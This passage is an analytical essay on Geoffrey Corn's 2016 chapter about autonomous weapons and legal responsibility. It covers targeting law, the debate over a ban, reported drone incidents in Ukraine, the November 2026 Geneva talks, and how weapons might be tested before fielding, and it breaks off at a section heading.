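# Geoffrey Corn on autonomous weapons and who answers for unlawful attacks

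## Geoffrey Corn's career and the law his argument uses

Geoffrey S. Corn is an American law professor and retired Army lieutenant colonel. He writes on the law of armed conflict, the international rules on how armies may fight, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law. His book chapter *Autonomous weapons systems* (Corn 2016) discusses weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. He argues that states will very likely build such weapons and that a total ban would be a mistake. But he would forbid a state to field one until tests and legal review give more confidence that it will obey the law than anyone can have in a trained soldier. If the weapon then attacks unlawfully because those checks were inadequate, he would hold the official who approved it criminally responsible. The commander who used it would answer only for misusing it.

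Geoffrey Corn is easy to confuse with Gary P. Corn of American University, who is also a former Army lawyer. Journalists often quote Gary Corn on military AI by surname only. The two have written together on the law of targeting.

### An Army career and the Gotovina trial

Corn started as an intelligence officer. According to his curriculum vitae, Texas Tech University's *Geoffrey Steven Corn*, he served in Panama in the mid-1980s, on staffs from an infantry battalion up to the regional command, while the scandal around Manuel Noriega's regime unsettled the country. He took his law degree in 1992 and moved to the Army's legal corps, where he prosecuted felonies for the 101st Airborne Division. He then taught at the Army's law school and later ran the defence of soldiers across the western United States, so he had worked on criminal liability for both the prosecution and the defence. In 2004–05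 he was the Army's senior adviser on the law of war. His faculty page, Texas Tech University's *Geoffrey S. Corn*, lists 21 years of service as an officer and a final year as a civilian adviser. He joined South Texas College of Law in Houston in 2005 and moved to Texas Tech in 2022.

This background shows in the chapter, where Corn thinks about a weapon the way an officer thinks about a recruit, asking who trained it, for what task, and how far a commander can trust it. He had also tried once before to apply a military doctrine of liability in a new setting, in a 2009 article with Adam Gershowitz. The article applied command responsibility, the rule that holds superiors responsible for their subordinates' war crimes, to supervising prosecutors whose staff commit misconduct.

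The trial of General Ante Gotovina illustrates Corn's view of targeting. In August 1995 the Croatian army shelled the town of Knin during Operation Storm, its campaign to retake territory from Serb rebels. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the United Nations court in The Hague, later tried Gotovina over the operation. Their artillery expert, the Dutch lieutenant-colonel Harry Konings, found that the Croatians had shelled Knin "without any military purpose", in the words of *Expert Against Expert*, a report by SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal. Corn thought the analysis was wrong and approached the defence himself, according to *Gotovina Defence Seek to Counter Random Shelling Claims*, from the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR).

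He testified over four days in September 2009. The defence needed to show that there were lawful targets inside a town full of civilians, and Corn gave examples. He said that about 40 per cent of the enemy's military communications used Knin's post and telephone centre, which made the building a military target, and that Gotovina could not have known how quickly the enemy might repair the damage. The prosecutor asked why the Croatians had not shelled the railway tracks outside the town instead of the station, which stood among houses. According to SENSE, Corn replied that this would have worked only if the enemy depended on a single line, and that armies traditionally hit railways at their junctions. In both answers, he judged Gotovina by what the general could know and needed to achieve at the time.

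The trial judges disagreed. In April 2011 they sentenced Gotovina to 24 years and his co-defendant Mladen Markač to 18. SENSE reported that Corn and eleven other specialists then asked the appeals judges to "reconsider and reject" the findings on unlawful shelling. In November 2012 the appeals chamber acquitted both men, three to two. In a footnote to his chapter, Corn cites the trial judgment as a sign that concern for civilians may be distorting the balance the law is supposed to strike between protecting them and military need. He does not mention his own part in the case. Much of his opposition to a ban comes from the same worry, that lawyers will impose rules soldiers cannot respect.

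### From a talk in Florence to a Cambridge book

The chapter grew out of a talk Corn gave in April 2014 at the European University Institute in Florence on how lawyers should review autonomous weapons before armies adopt them. By August he had put online a 20-page draft with a wider scope, "Autonomous Weapon Systems: Legal Consequences of 'Taking the Man Out of the Loop'". According to the abstract, Corn compared the weapon with a human soldier, called for more confidence in the weapon than in the soldier, and proposed moving the focus of responsibility to procurement. The published version keeps all three ideas.

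Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University who had co-written an essay against a ban, introduced the draft on the legal site Lawfare. Anderson (2014), in *Readings*, liked its frankness because Corn treated winning wars and protecting one's own troops as respectable reasons to want a new weapon. Anderson also agreed that the machine should meet a higher standard than the soldier. But he thought Corn's answers on accountability suited weapons far more advanced than any that engineers were on course to build. He added that commanders already constantly depend on information they cannot check, from radar, other units or a set of coordinates, and that autonomous weapons are no different.

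Cambridge University Press published the chapter online in August 2016, in the collection *Autonomous weapons systems*, edited by Nehal Bhuta and colleagues. By then Corn had changed "legal consequences" in the subtitle to "managing the inevitability", a stronger claim that he has to defend.

### The duties of an attacker

When Corn asks whether a weapon can obey the law, he mostly means the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions, which already bind human soldiers.

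Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects. A gun crew may fire on an enemy tank column, but not on the bus of refugees behind it, and the crew may not shell the whole road without aiming at the tanks. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits shelling the whole road in this way as an indiscriminate attack. It also prohibits attacks with any weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. Distinction is harder to apply to soldiers, because one who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, even though he still wears the same uniform.

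Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are close to it. The same article forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose a lone sniper is firing from the roof of an apartment block. He is a lawful target, but bombing the building and killing the dozens of families inside to stop him would almost certainly be excessive. A court asks what the attacker could reasonably expect when he made the decision, so a bad result does not by itself prove a violation. There is also no agreed formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, which is a large part of why critics doubt that anyone could program the rule.

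Article 57 of the Protocol sets out the duty of precautions in detail. Before and during an attack, the attacker must do what is feasible to check the target, choose means and timing that spare civilians, call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful, and give warning where circumstances permit. For example, an officer planning to strike an arms depot next to a market would confirm that the enemy still uses the depot, then wait until the traders have gone home.

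These rules govern particular attacks, but weapons review comes earlier, before any soldier has the weapon. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state, "in the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon", to determine whether using the weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". A lawyer reviewing a new artillery rocket, for example, would want test data on how far it strays from its aim point. If it strays by a kilometre, no crew could use it lawfully near a town. The article does not specify how to conduct the review. The United States never joined the Protocol, but it has reviewed its new weapons since 1975, and Corn thinks the duty arguably binds every state as customary law. He concedes that very few states have a serious review programme.

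Corn regards the review of an ordinary weapon as only a first step, since a soldier can still use a rifle that passes to kill civilians. Lawful use depends mostly on the judgment of the people who later decide when and where to fire. Corn's whole argument relies on the claim that, for a truly autonomous weapon, the decisive moment comes before anyone fields it.

### Command responsibility

A superior can be guilty of a subordinate's war crime in two ways. The first is uncontroversial, since a commander who shares the criminal purpose and assists in the crime is an accomplice, as anyone else would be. The second is command responsibility in the stricter sense, which also covers commanders who never wanted the crime but culpably failed to stop it.

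The founding case is that of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945 while his troops murdered and tortured civilians and prisoners on a huge scale. An American military commission in Manila convicted him of failing to control his men, without needing to find that he had ordered the killings, and sentenced him to death. The US Supreme Court let the judgment stand in February 1946, holding that a commander has a duty to take the measures within his power to protect civilians and prisoners. The Army hanged him later that month. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that American forces had done all they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and organisation and that the United States was now condemning him for losing control.

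Corn traces the "should have known" test to this decision, though the wording comes more from later law than from the Court's opinion. Under the test, ignorance is no defence for a commander who would have known of the crimes if he had done his job. Suppose a colonel receives several complaints that one of his companies is shooting detainees, but doesn't read them. If the shootings go on, he is liable even though he did not know about them. Corn values the rule chiefly because it makes commanders train their soldiers, keep themselves informed, and punish early misconduct before it spreads.

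Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, sets different standards for military commanders and other superiors. For military commanders, and people who effectively act as such, a prosecutor must show that they knew or should have known that their forces were committing or about to commit crimes. For other superiors, most of them civilians, the prosecutor must show that they knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes, and that the crimes concerned activities within their effective responsibility and control. In both cases, the superior must have had real control over the subordinates and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, stop them or report them for prosecution.

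The two standards differ widely. If a civilian minister were in the colonel's place, with the same unread complaints on his desk, carelessly failing to read them would not be enough to convict him. The prosecutor would have to prove that he was aware of clear information and chose to ignore it. Corn cites Article 28 several times but does not discuss this difference, which matters to his argument because the officials who approve weapons are often civilians.

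### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Corn defines autonomous weapons as those able to use artificial intelligence "to replicate human cognitive reasoning". He does not apply this definition strictly, since elsewhere in the chapter he calls the anti-personnel landmine "quintessentially autonomous", although a landmine cannot reason. His proposals are for "truly autonomous weapons", by which he means machines that assess what they see and decide whether to attack much as a soldier would.

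The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on the machine's ability to reason, so a fairly simple machine can qualify. The 2012 version, in force when Corn wrote, covered any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists' *Weapons Autonomy* reported. The 2023 revision dropped the word "human" and, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly included weapons that a supervisor can override but that need no further input from him. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these definitions depend mainly on the operator's role and not on how sophisticated the technology is. The wording may change because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon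 90 days to update the directive, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* records.

Weapons that meet the functional definition, or come close, have existed for decades. The Phalanx gun on American warships fires on incoming missiles by itself. Corn says it cannot tell a lawful target from a civilian one, but it is acceptable because little except a missile comes at a ship that low and fast. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* adds Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s and arguably qualifies. A more recent example is the V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence reported in use in February 2025. It can reportedly use AI to pick out and attack targets without an operator.

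Even the V2U falls well short of Corn's machine, from what is publicly known. Recognising a vehicle in a camera image is much easier than judging whether the men beside it are trying to surrender. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* found no public evidence that the Pentagon uses any of the most capable general AI models, which might seem closer to Corn's machine, inside an autonomous weapon. So today's weapons fit the Pentagon's definition far better than Corn's, and Anderson's 2014 reservation still applies. An officer who launches a Harpy chooses the area and the time, and so determines most of what the drone could hit. Corn's case for moving responsibility away from that officer assumes that the officer has almost no influence over the weapon's judgment.

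## Whether autonomous weapons should be banned

Corn's case against a ban starts from a prediction that states will develop, buy and use autonomous weapons, for three reasons. Arms makers stand to earn immense profits. Political leaders want to keep their own soldiers alive, especially in countries with volunteer armies, where strategists believe the public will not accept heavy losses. Governments also like to deal with threats before they grow, and a weapon that puts no troops at risk presumably makes that easier.

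Corn states his forecast with varying confidence. The subtitle uses the word "inevitability", but in the text he calls the spread of these weapons only "very likely". In the conclusion he describes only attempts to build a machine that reasons like a soldier as "almost inevitable". He also reports that many specialists doubt such a machine is possible, and he did not expect armies to be able to buy one in the foreseeable future. He is therefore defending the claim that armed forces will want a truly autonomous weapon if engineers can make one.

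Corn then gives a reason why many officers might not want autonomous weapons. Modern armies, the American one above all, rely on mission command, in which a commander gives subordinates the aim and leaves the method to them. Suppose a colonel tells a captain to keep the enemy from crossing a river before dawn. The captain finds the bridge destroyed, guesses that the enemy will try the ford upstream, and moves there without asking. The colonel can work this way only because he knows the captain and trusts his judgment. Corn quotes Army doctrine at length to show how much it emphasizes this trust, and he doubts that commanders could build it with a machine whose reasoning they cannot shape. He calls this a possible "Achilles heel", since the same lack of influence is his reason for moving legal responsibility away from the field commander. He adds that opponents of the weapons may be "pleasantly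 surprised" by how little enthusiasm generals show.

This reluctance probably matters less than he suggests. It applies to a machine that takes the captain's place, but nobody expects initiative from a drone that flies to an area and looks for tanks. His list of forces also leaves out jamming, which has mattered a great deal in Ukraine. When jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, a drone that can finish the attack alone is much more useful than one that can't, whatever the commander thinks of its judgment.

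### Landmines, the Phalanx and respect for the law

Corn builds his legal argument on two weapons that armies already have, the anti-personnel landmine and the Phalanx gun. A landmine explodes when something heavy enough steps on it or moves nearby, and it can kill a child or a soldier from the army that laid it as easily as an enemy. The Phalanx is no better at telling targets apart, yet most states have banned these mines and hardly anyone objects to the Phalanx. Corn attributes the difference to where the weapons are used, since all kinds of people walk across minefields, but the Phalanx rarely has anything but missiles to fire at.

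If he is right, a weapon is not unlawful merely because no human makes a decision at the moment it fires. A lawyer has to assess how likely it is to hit the wrong target where the army plans to use it. Corn reads American policy on mines the same way, because the United States stayed out of the mine ban but relied on mines that destroy themselves after a set time and restricted where troops could lay them. A ban on all autonomous weapons would ignore such differences in design and use. It would also forbid a future weapon that could tell fighters from civilians better than soldiers do.

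Corn's second argument is that the law keeps its authority among soldiers by allowing what makes military sense. Soldiers have to obey the law in mortal danger, and he fears that if lawyers forbid a useful weapon that can be used lawfully, soldiers will come to see the law as "a fiction at best". At worst, he says, they will claim to obey it while looking for ways round it. He still wants limits on armies, and he tells military leaders that a weapon unable to distinguish lawful targets has only "illusory" value to them.

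The evidence for this second argument is weak. Corn points to the major powers that refused to join treaties against weapons such as cluster munitions, but a state that openly stays out of a treaty is not evading it. Soldiers have also lived for decades with bans on weapons that would sometimes help them. Poison gas could be very effective against troops in tunnels, yet there is little sign that American or British soldiers respect the law less because it forbids gas. His fear is more plausible for a weapon that would save many of their own lives, but nobody knows yet whether autonomous weapons will do that.

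### The same authority to kill

Once a weapon has passed the tests, Corn would let it kill on the same terms as a soldier. In war, a soldier may shoot an enemy fighter on sight, even one who is asleep, unless that fighter has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight. Corn gives two reasons for this rule. A soldier who must first check whether each enemy is dangerous may die while checking, and an enemy whose troops are under constant threat everywhere finds it harder to seize the initiative.

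Corn concedes that the first reason mostly disappears when the attacker is a machine, since nobody is inside it to be endangered by a delay, and he rests his case on the second. If the law required robots, but not soldiers, to try to capture before killing, an enemy could hold one bridge against the robots with a handful of men and send everyone else to fight the human infantry at the next. Corn calls this an "unjustified windfall". A commander could still order a particular machine to attempt capture when the mission called for it, so Corn wants the machine to recognise when it should offer an enemy the chance to surrender.

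A critic can reply that the rule loses much of its moral justification when the attacker risks nothing. If a machine finds four sleeping soldiers and could easily wait for them to wake and surrender, killing them protects no one at that moment. But a pilot who flies an armed drone from a base thousands of kilometres away is in no danger either, and the law gives that pilot the same authority as any other soldier. Anyone who wants a stricter rule for machines because they are in no danger should want it for remote pilots too, or needs a different reason, which opponents of autonomous weapons believe they have.

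### The case for prohibition

Human Rights Watch opened the public campaign in November 2012 with *Losing Humanity*, a report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, and helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the next year. The report called for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. In one of its examples, a mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier can recognise a frightened parent and a game, while a machine might register two armed figures and a third person running towards it. Human Rights Watch also argued that robots have no compassion to restrain them, that leaders would go to war more easily if fewer of their own soldiers died, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what the machines did.

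Corn accepts much of this. He would forbid any official to approve a machine that can't tell the mother from an attacker. He and Human Rights Watch disagree about whether to prohibit the whole class of weapons now or judge each weapon by its tests.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which oversees respect for the Geneva Conventions, asked states to adopt a narrower ban, covering autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and any that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed human supervision and limits on their targets, where and how long they operate, and their use around civilians. Human Rights Watch has since moved towards a similar mix of bans and limits, based on meaningful human control over each attack.

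The Red Cross's rules would almost certainly allow the Phalanx, because it fires at missiles, usually over open sea, with a crew watching, but they would prohibit the anti-personnel mine. Corn's two examples are therefore a good argument against banning every weapon that fires by itself, but not against the Red Cross's position, which separates the two weapons as he does. They disagree about a machine that hunts soldiers and distinguishes them from civilians as well as a soldier would, because Corn would give it full authority to kill, whereas the Red Cross would ban it.

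The main reason for banning even that machine is human dignity. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, made this argument in the same Cambridge volume as Corn. Heyns argued that a person who decides to kill can at least grasp what a life is worth and may choose to hold fire. In his view, a machine treats the victim as data that matches a target, and the victim has nobody to ask for mercy. His objection would apply even if the machine never made a mistake.

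Corn barely addresses the dignity argument for a ban. His chapter raises it only in a footnote, where he quotes the Red Cross on the "deep discomfort" people feel at letting machines decide who dies. He then argues that sufficient confidence in a weapon's compliance with the law undermines a "purely humanitarian-based" demand for a ban, and concludes that there would be "no normative infirmity" in using it. That conclusion follows only if a weapon that kills within the law of armed conflict meets every moral requirement, which people who believe in the dignity argument deny.

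Corn's account of targeting contains the start of a reply to the dignity argument. As he describes it, the law already lets a soldier kill someone for belonging to the enemy force, with no judgment about that individual. A gunner who shells a trench ten kilometres away never sees the men in it, and they can't appeal to him. In the same volume, the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubted that an autonomous weapon wrongs its victims in a way that a crewed bomber does not. Supporters of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner, or whoever gave him the coordinates, decided that these men should die. They then have to explain why an officer who sends an autonomous weapon against a particular trench has not decided the same thing. Their argument is strongest when the officer knows only that the weapon will find a target somewhere over the next several hours.

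### Does the forecast defeat a ban?

Corn thinks that if his forecast is right, it is "unrealistic" to expect a prohibition, and just as unrealistic to expect lesser rules that would have much effect, such as a ban on using the weapons near civilians. But a forecast of what states will do if nobody stops them does not show how they would behave under a treaty.

States have banned some weapons after using them widely and others before fielding them widely. They produced enormous quantities of chemical weapons and used them throughout the First World War. Nearly every state has since joined the 1993 treaty banning them, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023. The treaty has not stopped every attack, since Syria used sarin in 2017, four years after joining, but it has made such weapons rare. By contrast, in 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people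 permanently before any army had fielded them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined that treaty. But armies gave up little, because the treaty let them keep the lasers they use to measure range and guide bombs.

Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban than either. Inspectors can count gas shells, but two identical-looking drones may differ only in whether the software waits for a person's approval. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whose essay Corn cites repeatedly, added that autonomy will arrive in small steps, so no obvious line separates an acceptable weapon from a forbidden one. These are better reasons to doubt a ban than the forecast, because they concern how a treaty would work once states had joined it.

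The landmine treaty offers the fullest evidence on the effects of a ban, and both sides can cite it. It opened for signature in December 1997, and by early 2025 it had more than 160 parties, which had destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines, and only about a dozen still do. The United States never joined, but it used almost none in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Several of the strongest armies rejected the ban, but it still changed what most armies did, including some outside the treaty.

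Then in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban treaty. All five border Russia, which had never joined and was using mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal while the war lasted, so it announced that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for. This fits Corn's warning that states will not keep to a rule that denies them something they badly want in war, but it fits his explanation of the ban less well. He wrote that military leaders widely thought the mine's benefits too small to justify its dangers, citing a 1997 appeal by retired generals, whereas these five governments have now reached the opposite conclusion about the same indiscriminate weapon.

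The five also left openly, after giving the notice the treaty requires, rather than pretending to comply as Corn feared armies would. Their stated reason, that the threat from Russia had grown, is more worrying for a ban on autonomous weapons. A state bordering Russia would have the same reason to leave such a treaty if Russia stayed out of it.

### The drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* seemed to confirm Corn's forecast. It described a Ukrainian test two years earlier with drones set to destroy anything in a given area. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, ten quadcopters flew to the front before their "Terminator Mode" took over. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," said Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker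 who described the test.

The OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, places the attack near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and calls it the "first confirmed instance" of its kind. "Confirmed" is too strong, because the story comes from one man who sells drones and the evidence of deaths is indirect. According to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, he says that he knows the project at first hand but that his present company took no part. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that human-piloted drones flew over afterwards and found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and that the team concluded the autonomous drones had killed them.

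If the account is true, somebody has used weapons of this kind against people, as Corn expected. But a drone that attacks anything in an area is much more like his landmine than his reasoning machine. It could not spare a soldier trying to surrender, or a villager who had stayed behind. Corn would refuse to approve it for any place where civilians might be, and the Red Cross would prohibit it everywhere, so neither can use the case against the other. But it does weaken the hope that armies will wait until a machine can comply with the law before letting one choose its targets.

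The test also seems to have been a single experiment. A Ukrainian commander quoted by InternetUA said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous drones and that people always make the key decisions. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) similarly say that armies have used, in a few places, drones that can strike by themselves but have not yet deployed them widely. However, Ukraine has already attributed three civilian deaths in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to a Russian drone with experimental AI targeting, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

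### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which they add protocols on particular weapons, such as the ban on blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Its seventh review conference met in Geneva in the third week of November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked delegates in a video message to move towards a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

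Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument by the middle of the week. ABC News reported that the conference eventually agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

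*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafting closely, though Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty. By Thursday evening, delegates had added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and weakened the new rules so that they would mainly clarify existing law. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text earlier in the week, but attributes these last objections to Russia.

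The result supports Corn's expectation that states would not soon agree on effective rules. It provides little evidence about his reason, the danger that soldiers will lose respect for an unrealistic law, because the talks failed when a few governments voted against the proposal under a rule that gives each of them a veto. The proposal would have opened negotiations on a mixture of prohibitions and restrictions, not the total ban he argues against, and states could have used those talks to protect weapons like the Phalanx.

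Løvold concludes that states which want a treaty must now seek it elsewhere. The landmine campaign did this in 1996, when the same convention produced only limits on mines. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and 122 signed a ban in December 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, and might hope to make the weapons shameful even for armies whose governments don't sign. Their task would be harder than Canada's, because many generals in 1997 thought they could manage without mines, whereas the war in Ukraine is leading armies to rely more on drones each year.

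## How to tell whether a weapon will obey the law

Without a treaty, each state decides for itself whether an autonomous weapon is good enough to field. Corn's method for deciding starts by comparing the weapon to a soldier. He admits this may sound inhuman, but argues that a soldier is already an autonomous weapon because he reasons for himself in battle and no superior can control every decision he makes. Armies send soldiers to war knowing that a few will commit crimes. Corn considers this lawful because training and command make it likely enough that a soldier will obey the law. He calls this assurance "compliance confidence" and asks how an army could have at least as much of it in a machine.

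### Where the comparison with a soldier breaks

A recruit learns in basic training to obey orders, including orders to hold fire when his instinct is to shoot. His unit then continues his training. His officers show him how seriously they take the law by what they praise and punish, and a sergeant who sees him hit a prisoner can deal with it the same day. Corn believes war crimes usually come from a unit's climate, its orders and its failure to punish early misconduct, all of which a commander can change.

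A commander can do none of this for a truly autonomous weapon. Corn likens it to a replacement soldier who reaches the front straight from basic training, and whose captain has to rely on whatever the instructors taught him. But the replacement, he adds, at least starts to learn the unit's habits on his first day, which the weapon does not. The field commander must take the weapon's judgment "on faith", so before fielding the weapon, the army has to determine whether it will obey the law.

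Corn doesn't discuss software updates, which complicate his argument. If a drone keeps attacking tractors, a commander can complain and may get a corrected version within days. This is a little like disciplining a soldier, except that engineers far away make the correction and it changes every other unit's drones too. The commander still can't shape the weapon's behavior himself, so Corn's conclusion still holds. But an army that updates its weapons has to approve them again each time, perhaps many times in a single war.

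### Three steps before fielding

Corn would first have the command that wants the weapon write down the weapon's task, its purpose and the limits on its use. He takes the idea from army orders, which might tell a unit to breach an obstacle (the task) so that friendly troops can get through (the purpose). In one of his examples, the weapon's task is to find and suppress air defences. In a much harder one, the weapon attacks enemy ground forces in a populated area so that friendly troops need not risk their lives there. A lawyer reviewing the first weapon would mainly ask how reliably it recognises a radar or a missile launcher, while a lawyer reviewing the second would need to know whether it can consistently tell fighters from residents.

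Later commanders can also learn from the written task what the weapon is not for. Armies similarly try not to send a unit trained for heavy fighting on a peacekeeping mission. Corn cites an inquiry that partly blamed training for American soldiers' abuses in Kosovo.

The second step is a set of national standards that every autonomous weapon must meet. The standards must give an army more confidence in the weapon than it has in a soldier who is ready to deploy. If the technology can't meet them, or if nobody can check that it does, the state must not field the weapon. Corn calls how to check "a complex question" and puts it outside the scope of his chapter. This is a serious gap because the whole scheme depends on the answer.

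The third step is the weapons review. Corn says a state that wants autonomous weapons must set up a formal review programme if it has none. It must assign only lawyers who are highly competent in the law of armed conflict and international law, and give them the chance to learn in depth how the weapon's artificial intelligence works. The state, normally through senior levels of its armed forces, must also set standards of review and testing that give high confidence, before the weapon is fielded, that it will obey the law.

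### Why the weapon needs more confidence than the soldier

Corn rejects a test that allows no errors, since no army could promise that a soldier will never break the law. He still wants more confidence in the weapon than in a soldier, partly because experts can examine a machine and, he argues, should be able to "debug" it to a degree of certainty that nobody can reach with a human being. Flaws in a person's judgment can stay hidden until he acts on them, as with Robert Bales, the American staff sergeant who murdered 16 Afghan villagers in March 2012. Corn also wants more confidence because the field commander will have almost no chance to correct the machine later.

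He also writes that there is no reason to demand more of the weapon than of the soldier, which seems to contradict this. The two statements are consistent if one concerns conduct and the other evidence. Neither the soldier nor the machine may shoot a man who has surrendered, but the army needs better evidence in advance that the machine will hold its fire. Another reason to require better evidence, which Corn doesn't give, is that Bales's flaws were his own, whereas a flaw in a weapon's software is present in every copy, so a thousand drones could make the same mistake at once.

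Corn applies the idea of equal conduct to proportionality. A staff planning an air strike can spend hours comparing the expected harm with the military gain, but an infantryman clearing a house has perhaps a second and in practice mostly asks whether the person in front of him is an enemy. So Corn would require a machine that replaces the infantryman to be very good at distinction, but not necessarily at "sophisticated proportionality balancing".

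That is a fair account of what soldiers can manage under fire, but the law still requires their attacks to be proportionate. A soldier about to throw a grenade into a room may hear children crying and stop. An autonomous weapon used in close combat would need to be at least as able to detect civilians and stop, or its approval would have to forbid it from using explosives in houses where families might be sheltering.

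### What a clean test record can show

Corn never puts a number on compliance confidence. The following illustration, which is not his, gives an idea of what a number would require.

Suppose a weapon goes through *n* trials in which it must decide whether to attack, and it makes no errors. If its true chance of error in each trial is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value of *p* is called a 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate, because a weapon with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial.

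Showing an error rate under 2 per cent therefore takes 150 trials without an error, and showing one under 0.1 per cent takes 3,000. If the weapon makes one error, the second figure rises to about 4,700. Even a weapon that passes all 3,000 trials could have an error rate as high as one wrong decision in 1,000. It is hard to say whether that is better than a soldier, because there is no reliable figure for how often soldiers get the same decisions wrong. An army that took Corn's standard literally would have to test soldiers in the same trials.

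An overall rate can also hide a weakness in the cases that matter most. If one trial in a hundred involves an enemy trying to surrender, 3,000 trials include only 30 surrenders. If the weapon recognises all 30, that shows only that it misses fewer than about 10 per cent of surrenders. To show that it misses fewer than 0.1 per cent, testers would have to stage 3,000 surrenders.

The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and representative of the battlefield, and both assumptions are weak in war. Three thousand runs over one training ground, with the same vehicles in the same light, are closer to a few trials repeated many times. Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but a simulated village contains only what its designers thought to include. The enemy will also try to make the tests unrepresentative by covering his guns, driving civilian vans and copying whatever the weapon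 has learned to ignore. If engineers change the software in response, the old test record no longer describes the weapon the army is using.

### Can experts debug a weapon?

Corn's claim about debugging suits a program whose rules a person wrote, because an engineer can find the faulty rule and correct it. Many modern targeting systems learn from examples instead. If one mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles, there may be no single faulty line to repair. An engineer can train it on more pictures of tractors, but the new training can also change how it responds to other things.

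Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) explain in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* why AI weapons are hard to check. The weapons' performance can fall quickly outside the conditions they were trained in, even when the difference would seem irrelevant to a person. A model trained on forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert. Training on many landscapes doesn't necessarily solve this. If engineers then keep adjusting the weapon to do well in European field tests, it may get worse in the tropics, and nobody may notice until it fights there. The systems are also partly opaque, so an auditor can't always establish why one chose a target. The paper argues for regulation and draws on other people's research rather than its own experiments, but its central point about unfamiliar conditions is well established.

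Corn demands that every state run its own weapons reviews. He suspects that many countries skip them because they buy weapons from abroad and assume that the producing state has checked them. A buyer can perhaps rely on that assumption for a rifle, but a drone that its makers tested over European farmland may behave differently in the buyer's hills or rice fields.

Shoker and Dorsey reach a similar conclusion about AI that advises human targeters. In *Testing the Limits*, published in August 2026, they argued that static tests of language models reveal little about how the models perform in a rushed military headquarters. They want testers to examine the model, data, operators and commanders together, at the speed at which they will work. One of their concerns, that tired people defer to a machine's confident-sounding advice, matters less for a weapon that attacks with nobody watching, but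 their demand for tests under the conditions of actual use applies fully to such a weapon.

Corn's claim is more plausible if he means that experts can test a machine more thoroughly than a person. Engineers can show a targeting system ten thousand variations of the same scene and replay what its sensors recorded after a failure, neither of which is possible with a recruit. So an army may be able to learn more about a machine than about a soldier in conditions it has thought to test. But war produces many conditions it hasn't thought to test, and in those a soldier's common sense is probably still safer to rely on.

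### A person at the moment of attack

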